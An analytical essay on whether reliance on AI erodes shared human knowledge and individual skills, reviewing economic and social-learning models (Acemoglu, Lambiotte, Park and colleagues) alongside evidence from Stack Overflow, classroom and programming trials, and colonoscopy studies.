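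One remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, regulators would first block the advice completely while people rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. This can work only if general knowledge is still above the threshold that applies without AI. The proof that this is the best policy of its kind depends on ranking policies by average welfare over an infinite future, which gives no weight to harm during a temporary ban, such as patients getting worse advice.

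The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, so that one person's effort teaches more people. In the model, this always raises welfare and lets a society tolerate more accurate AI. But the returns diminish quickly. When the group sharing knowledge is very large, doubling the tolerable accuracy requires squaring the group's size.

Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that a limit on accuracy is politically infeasible. No developer wants to make its own product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. An international limit would be hard to define, because accuracy has many dimensions, and hard to verify across borders. They accept that individual professions could set limits, since several already regulate the form of advice, and that warnings like those on medicines would be easier to introduce. They prefer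 better pooling, which is also the better option in the model because it doesn't require giving anyone bad advice.

### Is knowing the case really worthless alone?

The assumption that context-specific knowledge has no value alone makes collapse a total loss and removes all reward for effort once general knowledge has gone. But a patient can benefit from the right drug without knowing how it works. If context-specific knowledge had even a small value alone, people would still make some effort even with no general knowledge, and that effort would produce some. The stock of general knowledge could then fall very low but not to zero.

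The assumption is more plausible when someone has to interpret the advice, as a doctor does. It becomes less plausible as AI systems carry out whole tasks, because a person may then need neither kind of knowledge to get a good result.

In the main version of the model, the AI's advice also stays equally accurate when people's general knowledge declines. Kallel and El Louadi let its reliability decline along with that knowledge, and treat worsening advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction. But that prediction comes from their own version, so if AI advice remained good while public knowledge shrank, that would count against their version but not against the original. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a related danger, in which AI gets worse because developers train it on the output of earlier AI. In that case too, individually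 sensible choices leave people worse off as a group.

### What if AI adds to general knowledge?

The main version also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They add that AI can make human effort more useful to others, for example by helping a programmer turn a one-off repair into documentation.

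Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension on "synthetic data", where AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge in every period. Complete collapse is then impossible, although more accurate advice still lowers the stock. With a drift of 0.25 and no human contributions, an AI that added half as much as people originally did would sustain a stock of 1.56 out of 2, and one that added as much as they did would sustain the full 2. The extension therefore supports the original conclusion only if AI contributes much less than the people it discourages from contributing.

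Another extension lets more accurate AI improve the pooling of human knowledge. The stock of shared knowledge still vanishes when AI is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough. The higher the elasticity, meaning the more sharply people cut their effort, the faster pooling must improve.

Kallel and El Louadi also object to the model's fixed division of knowledge into two kinds. New skills, such as judging an AI system's output, may appear as old ones fade, and the model would include only the losses. This objection is fair, but it leaves open whether the new skills would be worth as much as the old ones.

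### Who keeps contributing?

Everyone in the model is alike and responds to the same incentive. Hollis Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who matter most, senior experts. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who help feed and raise children after they can no longer have their own, a role anthropologists have linked to the long human lifespan. In Robbins's view, senior experts teach, correct and maintain knowledge because others depend on them or because their reputation is at stake, so accurate AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing it.

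Mathematically, such people have the same effect as synthetic data, because they add a steady amount whatever everyone else does. In the example with an elasticity of 5, a 17 per cent cut in the reward led to complete collapse. If experts kept supplying 1 per cent of the original contributions, the stock would instead settle at about 0.8. After a 30 per cent cut, it would settle at about 0.35, so a few experts can prevent total collapse but not a severe decline.

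Robbins' argument is weaker over longer periods, because senior experts were once beginners. If beginners stop learning today, fewer experts will replace those who retire. Older people must also keep learning. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to Rogers' model and found that this alone did not resolve the paradox, because copying from the old still brings in nothing new.

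### The number nobody has measured

The elasticity of effort with respect to reward has not been measured, but a value of 4 would be high. It would mean that a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34 per cent. Doctors and lawyers must qualify before they can practise, and can face legal action if they are negligent, so their effort probably responds less than that. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that minimum years of medical training would lower the elasticity. Someone who learns only to finish a task, without supervision, may respond much more. Kallel and El Louadi therefore expect large differences between fields, which a single number for the whole economy would hide.

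The threshold of 4 applies if contributions to general knowledge rise in proportion to effort. If they rise only with the square root of effort, so that halving effort cuts them by 29 per cent, the threshold doubles to 8. Measuring the elasticity would therefore not settle the question unless researchers also measured how much of people's learning reaches others.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

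Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Fixing a bug mainly helps the programmer who has it, but a public explanation helps everyone who runs into the same bug later. This makes the site a good place to look for the externality in the model.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and expert users reduced their posting about as much as beginners did, so people were not just taking poor or trivial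 questions elsewhere.

The decline since then has been far larger. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users asked 109,120 questions in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026, a fall of 99 per cent in under four years.

AI can't be the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The yearly figures in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* show a fall from 2.18 million questions in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and newcomers had long had their questions closed, or voted down without explanation. But the yearly total then fell by 92 per cent in three years. The causes are harder to separate on a sister site for developers who use Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports a drop from 8,316 questions in 2022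 to 873 in 2025, but the cryptocurrency market slumped at about the same time, and an earlier slump had cut questions by 64 per cent.

Easy questions on well-covered subjects declined first. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had dropped from 33 to 7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 per cent. People seem to be saving the site for hard problems. But across 30 programming languages, the number of questions was about 80 per cent below its earlier trend. If the same was true of Python, there were also fewer advanced questions than before. By September 2026, the whole site received far fewer questions in total than the number of advanced questions it had once received.

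The site also tests Robbins' argument, because many of its experts answered strangers' questions only for reputation. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that people who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. A University of Auckland study, reported in The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most reputable ones withdrew at an accelerating rate. These experts still had their reason to help, but many people stopped asking because they could get accurate advice from AI. Experts who contribute by answering questions may therefore not be as steady a source as Robbins hopes.

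### Lost, or moved somewhere private?

All these figures count new contributions, not how much programmers know. Stack Overflow's archive of roughly 24 million questions is still there, though its answers will become outdated as programming tools change. The company's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge".

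Kallel and El Louadi also raise the possibility that programmers are reasoning as much as before, but in private chats with AI and on company websites that outsiders can't see. Counting posts on a public site can't distinguish this from a real loss.

Moving to private channels would still change who benefits. Kim and colleagues note that nobody in the community checks a private chat or stores it in a public archive. If the solution stays in the chat, the next programmer has to find it again, which is the loss in the model. If an AI company trains its next system on the chat, the knowledge can reach millions of people, perhaps faster than a forum post would have. But then the company owns it, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that competitors and the public can't use it to build anything better.

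The fall in public questions fits the first step of the collapse model, in which people contribute less once AI helps them privately. It doesn't show that general knowledge has declined, or that any decline has made people less willing to learn. Public questions would also fall if AI answered most questions well and few people needed to ask in public. In Rogers' model, people would start finding things out for themselves again if the answers became unreliable. Han and colleagues found some sign of this up to late 2025, as a growing share of questions were about subjects with little existing material. But the total number of questions has kept falling since, and a site with under a thousand a month may no longer have enough experts to answer people who come back.

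## Why might a population that relies on AI not go back?

In the knowledge-collapse model, people who give up AI can still learn as well as they ever could. That may be too optimistic, because someone who has relied on AI for years may have lost their own skill. In Lambiotte's November 2026 model of this loss of skill, a whole population can go on using AI even though everyone would earn more as an expert without it.

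Each person does the same kind of task, either alone or with AI. Working alone earns s, the person's own skill, which runs from 0 to 1. Working with AI earns b, which is the same for everyone. Skill changes as follows:

ds/dt = λ(1 − s) for someone working alone

ds/dt = −λs for someone using AI

Practice moves skill towards 1 and reliance moves it towards 0, at the same rate λ in the basic version.

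Every so often, each person looks at someone chosen at random. If one of them uses AI and the other doesn't, the first person switches to the other's way of working with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times how much more the other person earns. The probability is therefore 50 per cent if they earn the same, and 70 per cent if the other person earns 0.5 more. People can copy the way of working but not the skill, so an AI user who gives up AI after seeing an expert do well earns only what their own faded skill is worth.

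To give the model a time scale, Lambiotte supposes that people reconsider about once a week. Skills in the main example then adapt over about five weeks. A complete beginner who works alone reaches a skill of 0.18 after one week and 0.63 after five.

### Why leaving is harder than joining

Suppose everyone is an expert and earns 1. The first person to try AI earns b, so AI spreads only if b is above 1.

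Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left. Someone who stops earns almost nothing at first. They improve with practice, which makes others more likely to copy them, but they also keep seeing people who earn b with AI, and may go back to it. Anyone who copies them also starts with no skill. The population returns to working alone only if each person who leaves is copied, on average, by more than one other before going back. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when the leavers' skill, averaged over the time they stay away from AI, is greater than b. In the main example, this requires b to be below 0.32.

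| What AI earns (b) | A population of experts | A population of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Keeps working alone | Goes back to working alone |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | Keeps working alone | Keeps using AI, and earns less than experts would |
| Above 1 | Switches to AI | Keeps using AI, and earns more than experts would |

Between 0.32 and 1, two ways of working are stable, and which one people use depends on the population's history. If skills didn't fade, both thresholds would be 1 and this range would not exist.

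At b = 0.6, Lambiotte's formulas imply that people who stop using AI last about a week and a half without it on average, and that their skill averages 0.26 during that time. They would need about four and a half weeks without AI to earn as much as the AI users around them. Ten leavers persuade about six others, those six persuade three or four, and the movement dies out. In simulations with 20 leavers among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a general return vanished as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34, as the formula predicts.

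### When is the AI state a poor one?

With b = 0.6, everyone earns 0.6 but would earn 1 if they were all experts. The AI state is still stable, so the population is in a poor local optimum by the model's measure, earnings.

When b is above 1, everyone earns more with AI than the best expert could earn alone, so the AI state is not poor by that measure. People still lose their skills, but the result is poor only if we count something the model leaves out, such as the ability to cope when AI fails or the knowledge that others gain from one person's practice. The trap in the basic model therefore requires AI that is good enough to keep people from leaving but worse than the experts they could become. AI is improving quickly, so this may be true of fewer and fewer tasks.

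An important exception arises when Lambiotte considers crowding, where AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. AI users then earn b − cx, where x is the share of people using AI and c is the strength of the effect. If b = 1.1 and c = 0.3, the first person to adopt AI earns nearly 1.1, which is more than an expert, so AI spreads. Once everyone has adopted it, they all earn 0.8. The return threshold rises by c to 0.62, but b is still well above it, so nobody goes back for long. The experts end up worse off, even though AI beat expert work when they began to adopt it.

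Crowding can also prevent lock-in. If crowding is strong enough, or if people stick with their choices long enough to relearn, some people use AI and others work alone, and the balance shifts smoothly as AI gets better or worse.

### How a few months of cheap AI could have lasting effects

Without crowding, experts would never adopt an AI that earns only 0.6, so something must first have made AI more attractive. Lambiotte's example is a period of low prices. In this part of the analysis, people also experiment occasionally, with a 2 per cent chance of choosing a way of working at random each time they reconsider.

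Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. When the increase lasted 15 time units, the population returned to working mostly alone in all 20 simulations. When it lasted 16 units, high AI use persisted in 30 per cent of the simulations, and from 17 units on, it persisted in all of them. Seventeen units is about four months if people reconsider weekly. With less experimentation (0.5 per cent), the increase had to last about 24 units for high AI use to persist, because AI use started from a smaller base.

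Adoption showed the same hysteresis when b rose slowly and then fell. It passed one half when b had risen to 0.86, but fell back below one half only when b had dropped to 0.45. Experimentation keeps supplying examples of the other way of working, so it helps people to leave as well as to join. It narrows the range of b in which both states are stable from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

"Lasting" means adoption was still above one half 400 time units later, or nearly eight years on the weekly scale. Lambiotte notes that chance would eventually free any finite population in which people experiment. AI would also have to become less attractive again after people had adopted it. Higher prices could do that, but AI systems themselves have been improving.

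### Could people simply wait?

In the example with b = 0.6, an AI user who looked ahead could escape even if no one else changed. They would lose income at first, but after about eleven weeks they would have earned more in total than someone who had kept using AI, and from then on they would earn almost 1 instead of 0.6. People remain stuck because they judge each way of working by what others earn today and give up within two weeks.

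Without crowding, Lambiotte's trap is more like the London commuters' habit than a true collective trap. The fourth premise, that no small step by individuals leads out, holds only if eleven weeks of perseverance is more than a small step. The premise is more plausible for skills that take longer to regain. If relearning took two years instead of five weeks, someone who stopped relying on AI would need about four and a half years to break even, and few people could keep going that long.

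Employers may not wait either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises an "augmentation trap" described by Caosun and Aral, in which AI leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes. It arises when whoever decides how much AI to use has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker personally. Such a manager makes no mistake by their own standards. The people Lambiotte describes don't look ahead at all, but this trap can arise even when the decision-maker does, because someone else loses the skill.

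### Does it matter how quickly skills fade?

In Lambiotte's model, faster skill loss doesn't change the return threshold. Someone who leaves a population with no skill left starts from zero however quickly the skill disappeared, and only the speed of relearning determines how far they get. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. In the simulations, quadrupling the speed of loss made no difference to the chance of return.

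The speed at which skills fade matters earlier, while people still have skill to lose. At b = 0.6, the tipping point beyond which everyone ends up using AI is 71 per cent adoption if skills fade at half the basic rate, and 48 per cent if they fade at twice the basic rate. These figures apply to populations whose skills have already adjusted to their way of working. Faster loss also shortens the period of cheap AI needed for lasting reliance, from about 37 time units at the slowest rate tested to 11 at the fastest.

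AI tools that keep their users thinking would slow the loss, giving a society more time before it became dependent. Training for people who want to work without AI would make it easier to go back once it was.

### Why average skill can mislead

Suppose two populations each have 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, again with b = 0.6. In the first, 90 per cent of those who work alone are experts, compared with 47 per cent of AI users. In the second, the figures are 30 per cent and 73 per cent. According to the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations, the first population gives up AI and the second ends with everyone using it.

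People decide whether to stop using AI by looking at those who work without it. If those people are experts, stopping looks worthwhile. An expert who uses AI earns the same as any other AI user, so nobody can see their skill, and it fades until they stop using AI. In this case, a unit of skill held by someone working without AI had about 2.9 times as much influence on the outcome as a unit held by an AI user. When skills faded twice as fast, the ratio was about five.

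A survey that reported only AI use and average skill would therefore miss how skill is spread among people who work alone, which helps decide the outcome in the model because the least skilled of them switch to AI first. In simulations that started at 70 per cent adoption, predictions based on average skill alone were right 86 per cent of the time, while those that included who held the skill and how it was spread were right 97 per cent of the time.

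### Does lock-in survive when people differ?

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (October 2026) uses a model with nearly the same ingredients as Lambiotte's, including crowding. Frigerio and colleagues first gave everyone the average skill. As AI improved, the population jumped to high AI use when AI's benefit reached 0.92, and went back only when the benefit fell to 0.33. When they instead tracked each person's skill, and skills changed about as fast as people changed their way of working, the jumps occurred at 0.96 and 0.79. The range of benefit in which AI use depends on the population's history was therefore more than two thirds smaller.

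Lock-in shrank because people who work without AI keep practising, so they remain good at the task and worth copying even when average skill falls. If people stick with their choices for long enough compared with the time skills take to change, lock-in disappears completely.

But the population may then split into people with high skill and people with little. In one comparison, 40 per cent of people used AI and average skill was 0.6 in both cases. If people often changed how they worked, nearly everyone's skill was close to that average, but if they rarely did, most people had either nearly full skill or almost none. So a society could avoid collective lock-in and still have a large group who can't do the work without AI.

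In the same model, making AI outputs more diverse can make reliance on AI harder to reverse. More diverse outputs keep AI-assisted work distinctive even when many people use AI, which weakens the crowding that had been holding AI use back. In the paper's example, the benefit at which people adopt AI hardly moved, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the benefit at which they give it up again fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues don't conclude that AI should be less diverse, since they held everything else fixed and more varied outputs could be valuable in themselves.

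### Can one person get stuck alone?

This kind of trap can arise without imitation. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a single person who hands over more work when a tool is easily available and their competence has slipped. In the model, a well-trained person stays competent until the tool is available more than about 87 per cent of the time. After losing the skill, they recover it only if availability drops below about 38 per cent. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent whenever availability is above about 38 per cent.

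Two people with the same access to the same tool can therefore end up in opposite states, depending on whether they learned the skill before they started using the tool. This is a more precise form of the familiar advice to teach arithmetic before calculators, and it suggests that never learning a skill (never-skilling) is a greater danger than losing one (deskilling).

Krakauer also argues that opaque tools, whose workings a user can't reconstruct, destroy even an expert's competence. That conclusion depends on the equations' questionable assumption that a tool's transparency limits how much anyone can learn, even from the steps they do themselves. Real navigators can practise with a paper map on days when they don't use satellite navigation. Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skills fade as strong, but the evidence for the model's two stable states as only indirect.

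### The enrichment paradox

The starkest predictions come from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They borrow the name from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a system of predators and prey. Here the richer resource is better AI. With H for human capability and D for the share of work that people delegate, both from 0 to 1, their main equation is:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

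In Battu's model, people learn only from work they do themselves, at a rate set by α, and forget at a rate set by β. Learning also depends on what they already know. With no delegation, people at H = 0.5 learn about 25 times as fast as people at H = 0, and the trap depends on this slow relearning from scratch. Lambiotte assumes instead that complete beginners improve fastest, and still gets a trap. So a trap can form without slow relearning if people also imitate each other.

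People delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and social pressure adds to this. In simulations with 100 people, human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Depending on the assumptions, the fall was steepest at a K between about 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations alone, the skilled state stays stable until K = 1, but random events in the simulations push people out of it earlier.

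Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023, which would put today's AI far past the threshold. They treat these scores as upper bounds, because tests can overstate how well AI does real work.

The paper also calibrates its model to results from four groups: students, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. This provides little evidence about the threshold, because each group's forgetting rate was chosen to match a single measured decline, which always gives a perfect fit. The rates were also calculated with the formula for simple exponential decay, which has no threshold. Two of the declines are rough conversions. The 30 per cent for navigation comes from a correlation between use and memory loss, and the 38 per cent for pilots is the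 share who failed a task, not the average amount of skill they lost.

Another test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted the scores well with three parameters, but it used internet adoption to measure delegation, and nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the predicted threshold or the two stable states.

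The claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo looks too strong. Recovery took between 28 and 78 units of time, depending on the value chosen for the small constant that allows learning to restart from nothing. Learning is slow at first, but it speeds up as people regain some capability.

In the model, regular practice helped people keep some of their capability. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI left them with a capability of 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rule. That is 92 per cent more, but they had still lost more than two thirds of what they could do. With a 40 per cent requirement, they kept 0.53. Unplanned outages had a similar effect because they forced people to practise.

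### When leaving alone doesn't pay

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, by Angjelin Hila, compares people who check AI output carefully with people who accept it by default. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone gets 3 if all check and 2 if nobody does. A careless user among careful ones gets 4, by saving effort while relying on other people's standards, and a careful user among careless ones gets 1. Each person then does better by not checking, whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with 2. Anyone who goes back to checking alone drops from 2 to 1, and waiting longer doesn't help.

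Hila's account is about careless use, so people could escape the problem by checking AI's work better, without giving up AI. In this account, a persistent minority who value understanding or accuracy could stop careless use from becoming universal. Institutions could also change the payoffs, such as by requiring people to disclose AI use and penalising unchecked errors. Even the bad outcome may not last, because errors could accumulate until users noticed them. Hila fits none of this to data, and real payoffs will have this structure in some cases but not others. For example, a programmer whose unchecked code breaks the next morning has a strong private reason to check it.

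Competition between groups might also help. In the simulations of *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), people who used AI as a substitute for their own skill displaced everyone else when only individuals competed. Using AI as a complement put individuals at a disadvantage but helped their group keep improving, and this use could survive when groups also competed. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) treats AI use as something that spreads by contact, like an infection, and looks to slower transmission and easier recovery as remedies.

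### What would change if AI helped people relearn?

None of these models has been fitted to data on how people adopt and give up AI. Field tests of hysteresis would need to follow the same people as AI became more and then less attractive. Until then, numbers such as 0.32 and 16 time units show only what the models' assumptions imply.

Some of those assumptions exaggerate the trap. Lambiotte's basic model gives every AI user the same earnings, but an expert may get more out of AI than a beginner. When Lambiotte let AI users also benefit from their own skill, the range with two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 at the strongest setting tested. In a version where people copied only those who earned more than they did, two stable states remained, but a core of highly skilled people kept working alone and could teach others.

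Lambiotte's model leaves out the possibility that AI helps people learn, which may be its most important omission. In the model, using AI always erodes skill, and people who stop using it relearn without help. A good AI tutor could change both. By Lambiotte's formula, relearning would have to be a little over three times as fast for a population with b = 0.6 to go back. Whether AI tutoring can achieve that will depend on the skill and on whether people use the tutor to practise or to get the answer.

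## What happens to people's skills when the AI is taken away?

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and then took a test without AI. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. One practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a tutor that ran on the same AI model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of answers, and the third without AI. The pupils came from about fifty ordinary classrooms in grades nine to eleven, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

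During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the test, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor prevented most of this harm, but its users did no better than the pupils who had practised without AI, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out.

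This is never-skilling on a small scale. The chatbot group learned less of what the sessions were meant to teach, though they didn't lose mathematics they already knew. The pupils without AI had the lowest practice grades but came joint first on the test, so the grades were a poor guide to how much pupils had learned.

The tutor's result also matters for Lambiotte's model. In its main example, a population gives up AI only if people relearn skills a little over three times as fast. The Turkish pupils learned no faster with the tutor than without it. Newer tutors may do better, and a forgotten skill may be easier to learn the second time, but a tutor that merely does no harm would not bring relearning up to that speed.

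### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, ran a smaller trial with adults, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers through an outside crowd-work platform and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent gap. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

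The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
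| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But these groups were very small, and people chose how to use the AI. More curious programmers may have asked better questions, and might have scored higher anyway. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that access reduced learning on average, but the table only suggests which uses were responsible.

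The assistant in this trial was a chatbot, so people at least had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which need fewer questions. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the comparison group used AI despite being told to work without it.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested adults on fraction arithmetic, which most of them could already do. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 problems, and about half of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The group that lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the other group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The whole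 session took about 13 minutes.

A flaw in the design may have widened that gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, replaced this check with a pretest taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with people who had had AI solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had had AI solved 76 per cent of the final problems and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

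How people used the AI seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. People who had the AI but said they hadn't used it did best, solving 89 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but that was only three easy problems, so the people who ignored the AI may have been better at fractions or keener to do them.

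The AI users had practised less just before the test, and may also have got used to instant answers. Ten minutes is too short for them to have forgotten fractions. The paper suggests that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. Working alone then feels harder, which makes AI more attractive the next time. If that is right, the loss would reinforce itself, which is the second of the four premises behind lock-in. But the experiments can't show this, because each was a single session and the test came immediately after the AI was removed. The effect could have worn off within the hour. Skipping a problem also had no consequences for participants, unlike giving up on a task at work.

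Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how much it cost to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away, and their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work could overestimate a worker's skill in the same way. The study also linked more independent effort to larger gains in ability. Its statistical model tries to separate people's initial ability from their gains, but people chose how hard to try, so the effort may not have caused the gains.

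Two better-known studies are weaker evidence of skill loss. MIT's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with and without AI. Its sample was small, and weaker brain activity during an easier task is not in itself a loss of skill. A 2025 Microsoft survey asked 319 knowledge workers how much effort they put into critical thinking when they used AI, but didn't test what they could do. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys may not show whether AI caused what people report.

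### When people kept what they had gained

The best evidence against deskilling comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, many of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by much more among the least skilled.

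The AI system occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during these failures with chats from before the workers had AI. Workers were faster during the failures, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had eroded their skill. The improvement grew with exposure, from hardly any among workers who lost the AI after one month to a clear gain among those who lost it after three. Only workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely showed this improvement.

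The size of the effect is doubtful. Compared with chats before the AI was introduced, chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages but only 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the system was working. People are unlikely to work faster without the AI than with it, so customers probably had different problems during the outages, a possibility Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem.

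The job itself may have protected people's skills. Workers followed only about 38 per cent of the suggestions, and even on a normal day the system offered none in 30 to 40 per cent of chats. So they kept practising without AI, like the people in Park's model who must do some tasks alone. A suggested reply also shows the worker how a better colleague might handle the customer, and the worker can see at once how the customer reacts.

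Writing may work the same way. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, asked people to practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool put in less effort than those who practised alone, but wrote better letters without help a day later. In a further experiment, reported in the same paper under the title *Coach not crutch*, people who only saw an AI-written letter did as well as those who had practised with the tool, so people apparently learned from the AI's example.

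A third positive result is harder to interpret. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people had to find the root cause of a problem, with or without AI, and then answer follow-up questions without it. Earlier access to AI raised less educated participants' follow-up scores by 0.171 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The more educated group showed no sign of harm. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so people may have remembered the AI's analysis without becoming better at solving new problems.

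Some studies have found neither a lasting gain in skill nor a loss. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and others in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after it was taken away. Wiles and others likened AI to an "exoskeleton". Losing the help of a tool is different from losing a skill, though results like this are sometimes presented as evidence of deskilling.

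### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors there then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

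*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, even long-established skills can decline quickly.

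AI may not have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods were different people. Those in the second were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme and they could take more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and the centres had no data on how long each examination took.

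Other measures fell less or not at all. The average number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced ones stayed at about 0.06. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are rare, so a study this size could easily miss a change in their number.

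The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls. Unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues recognise that this may explain part of the result.

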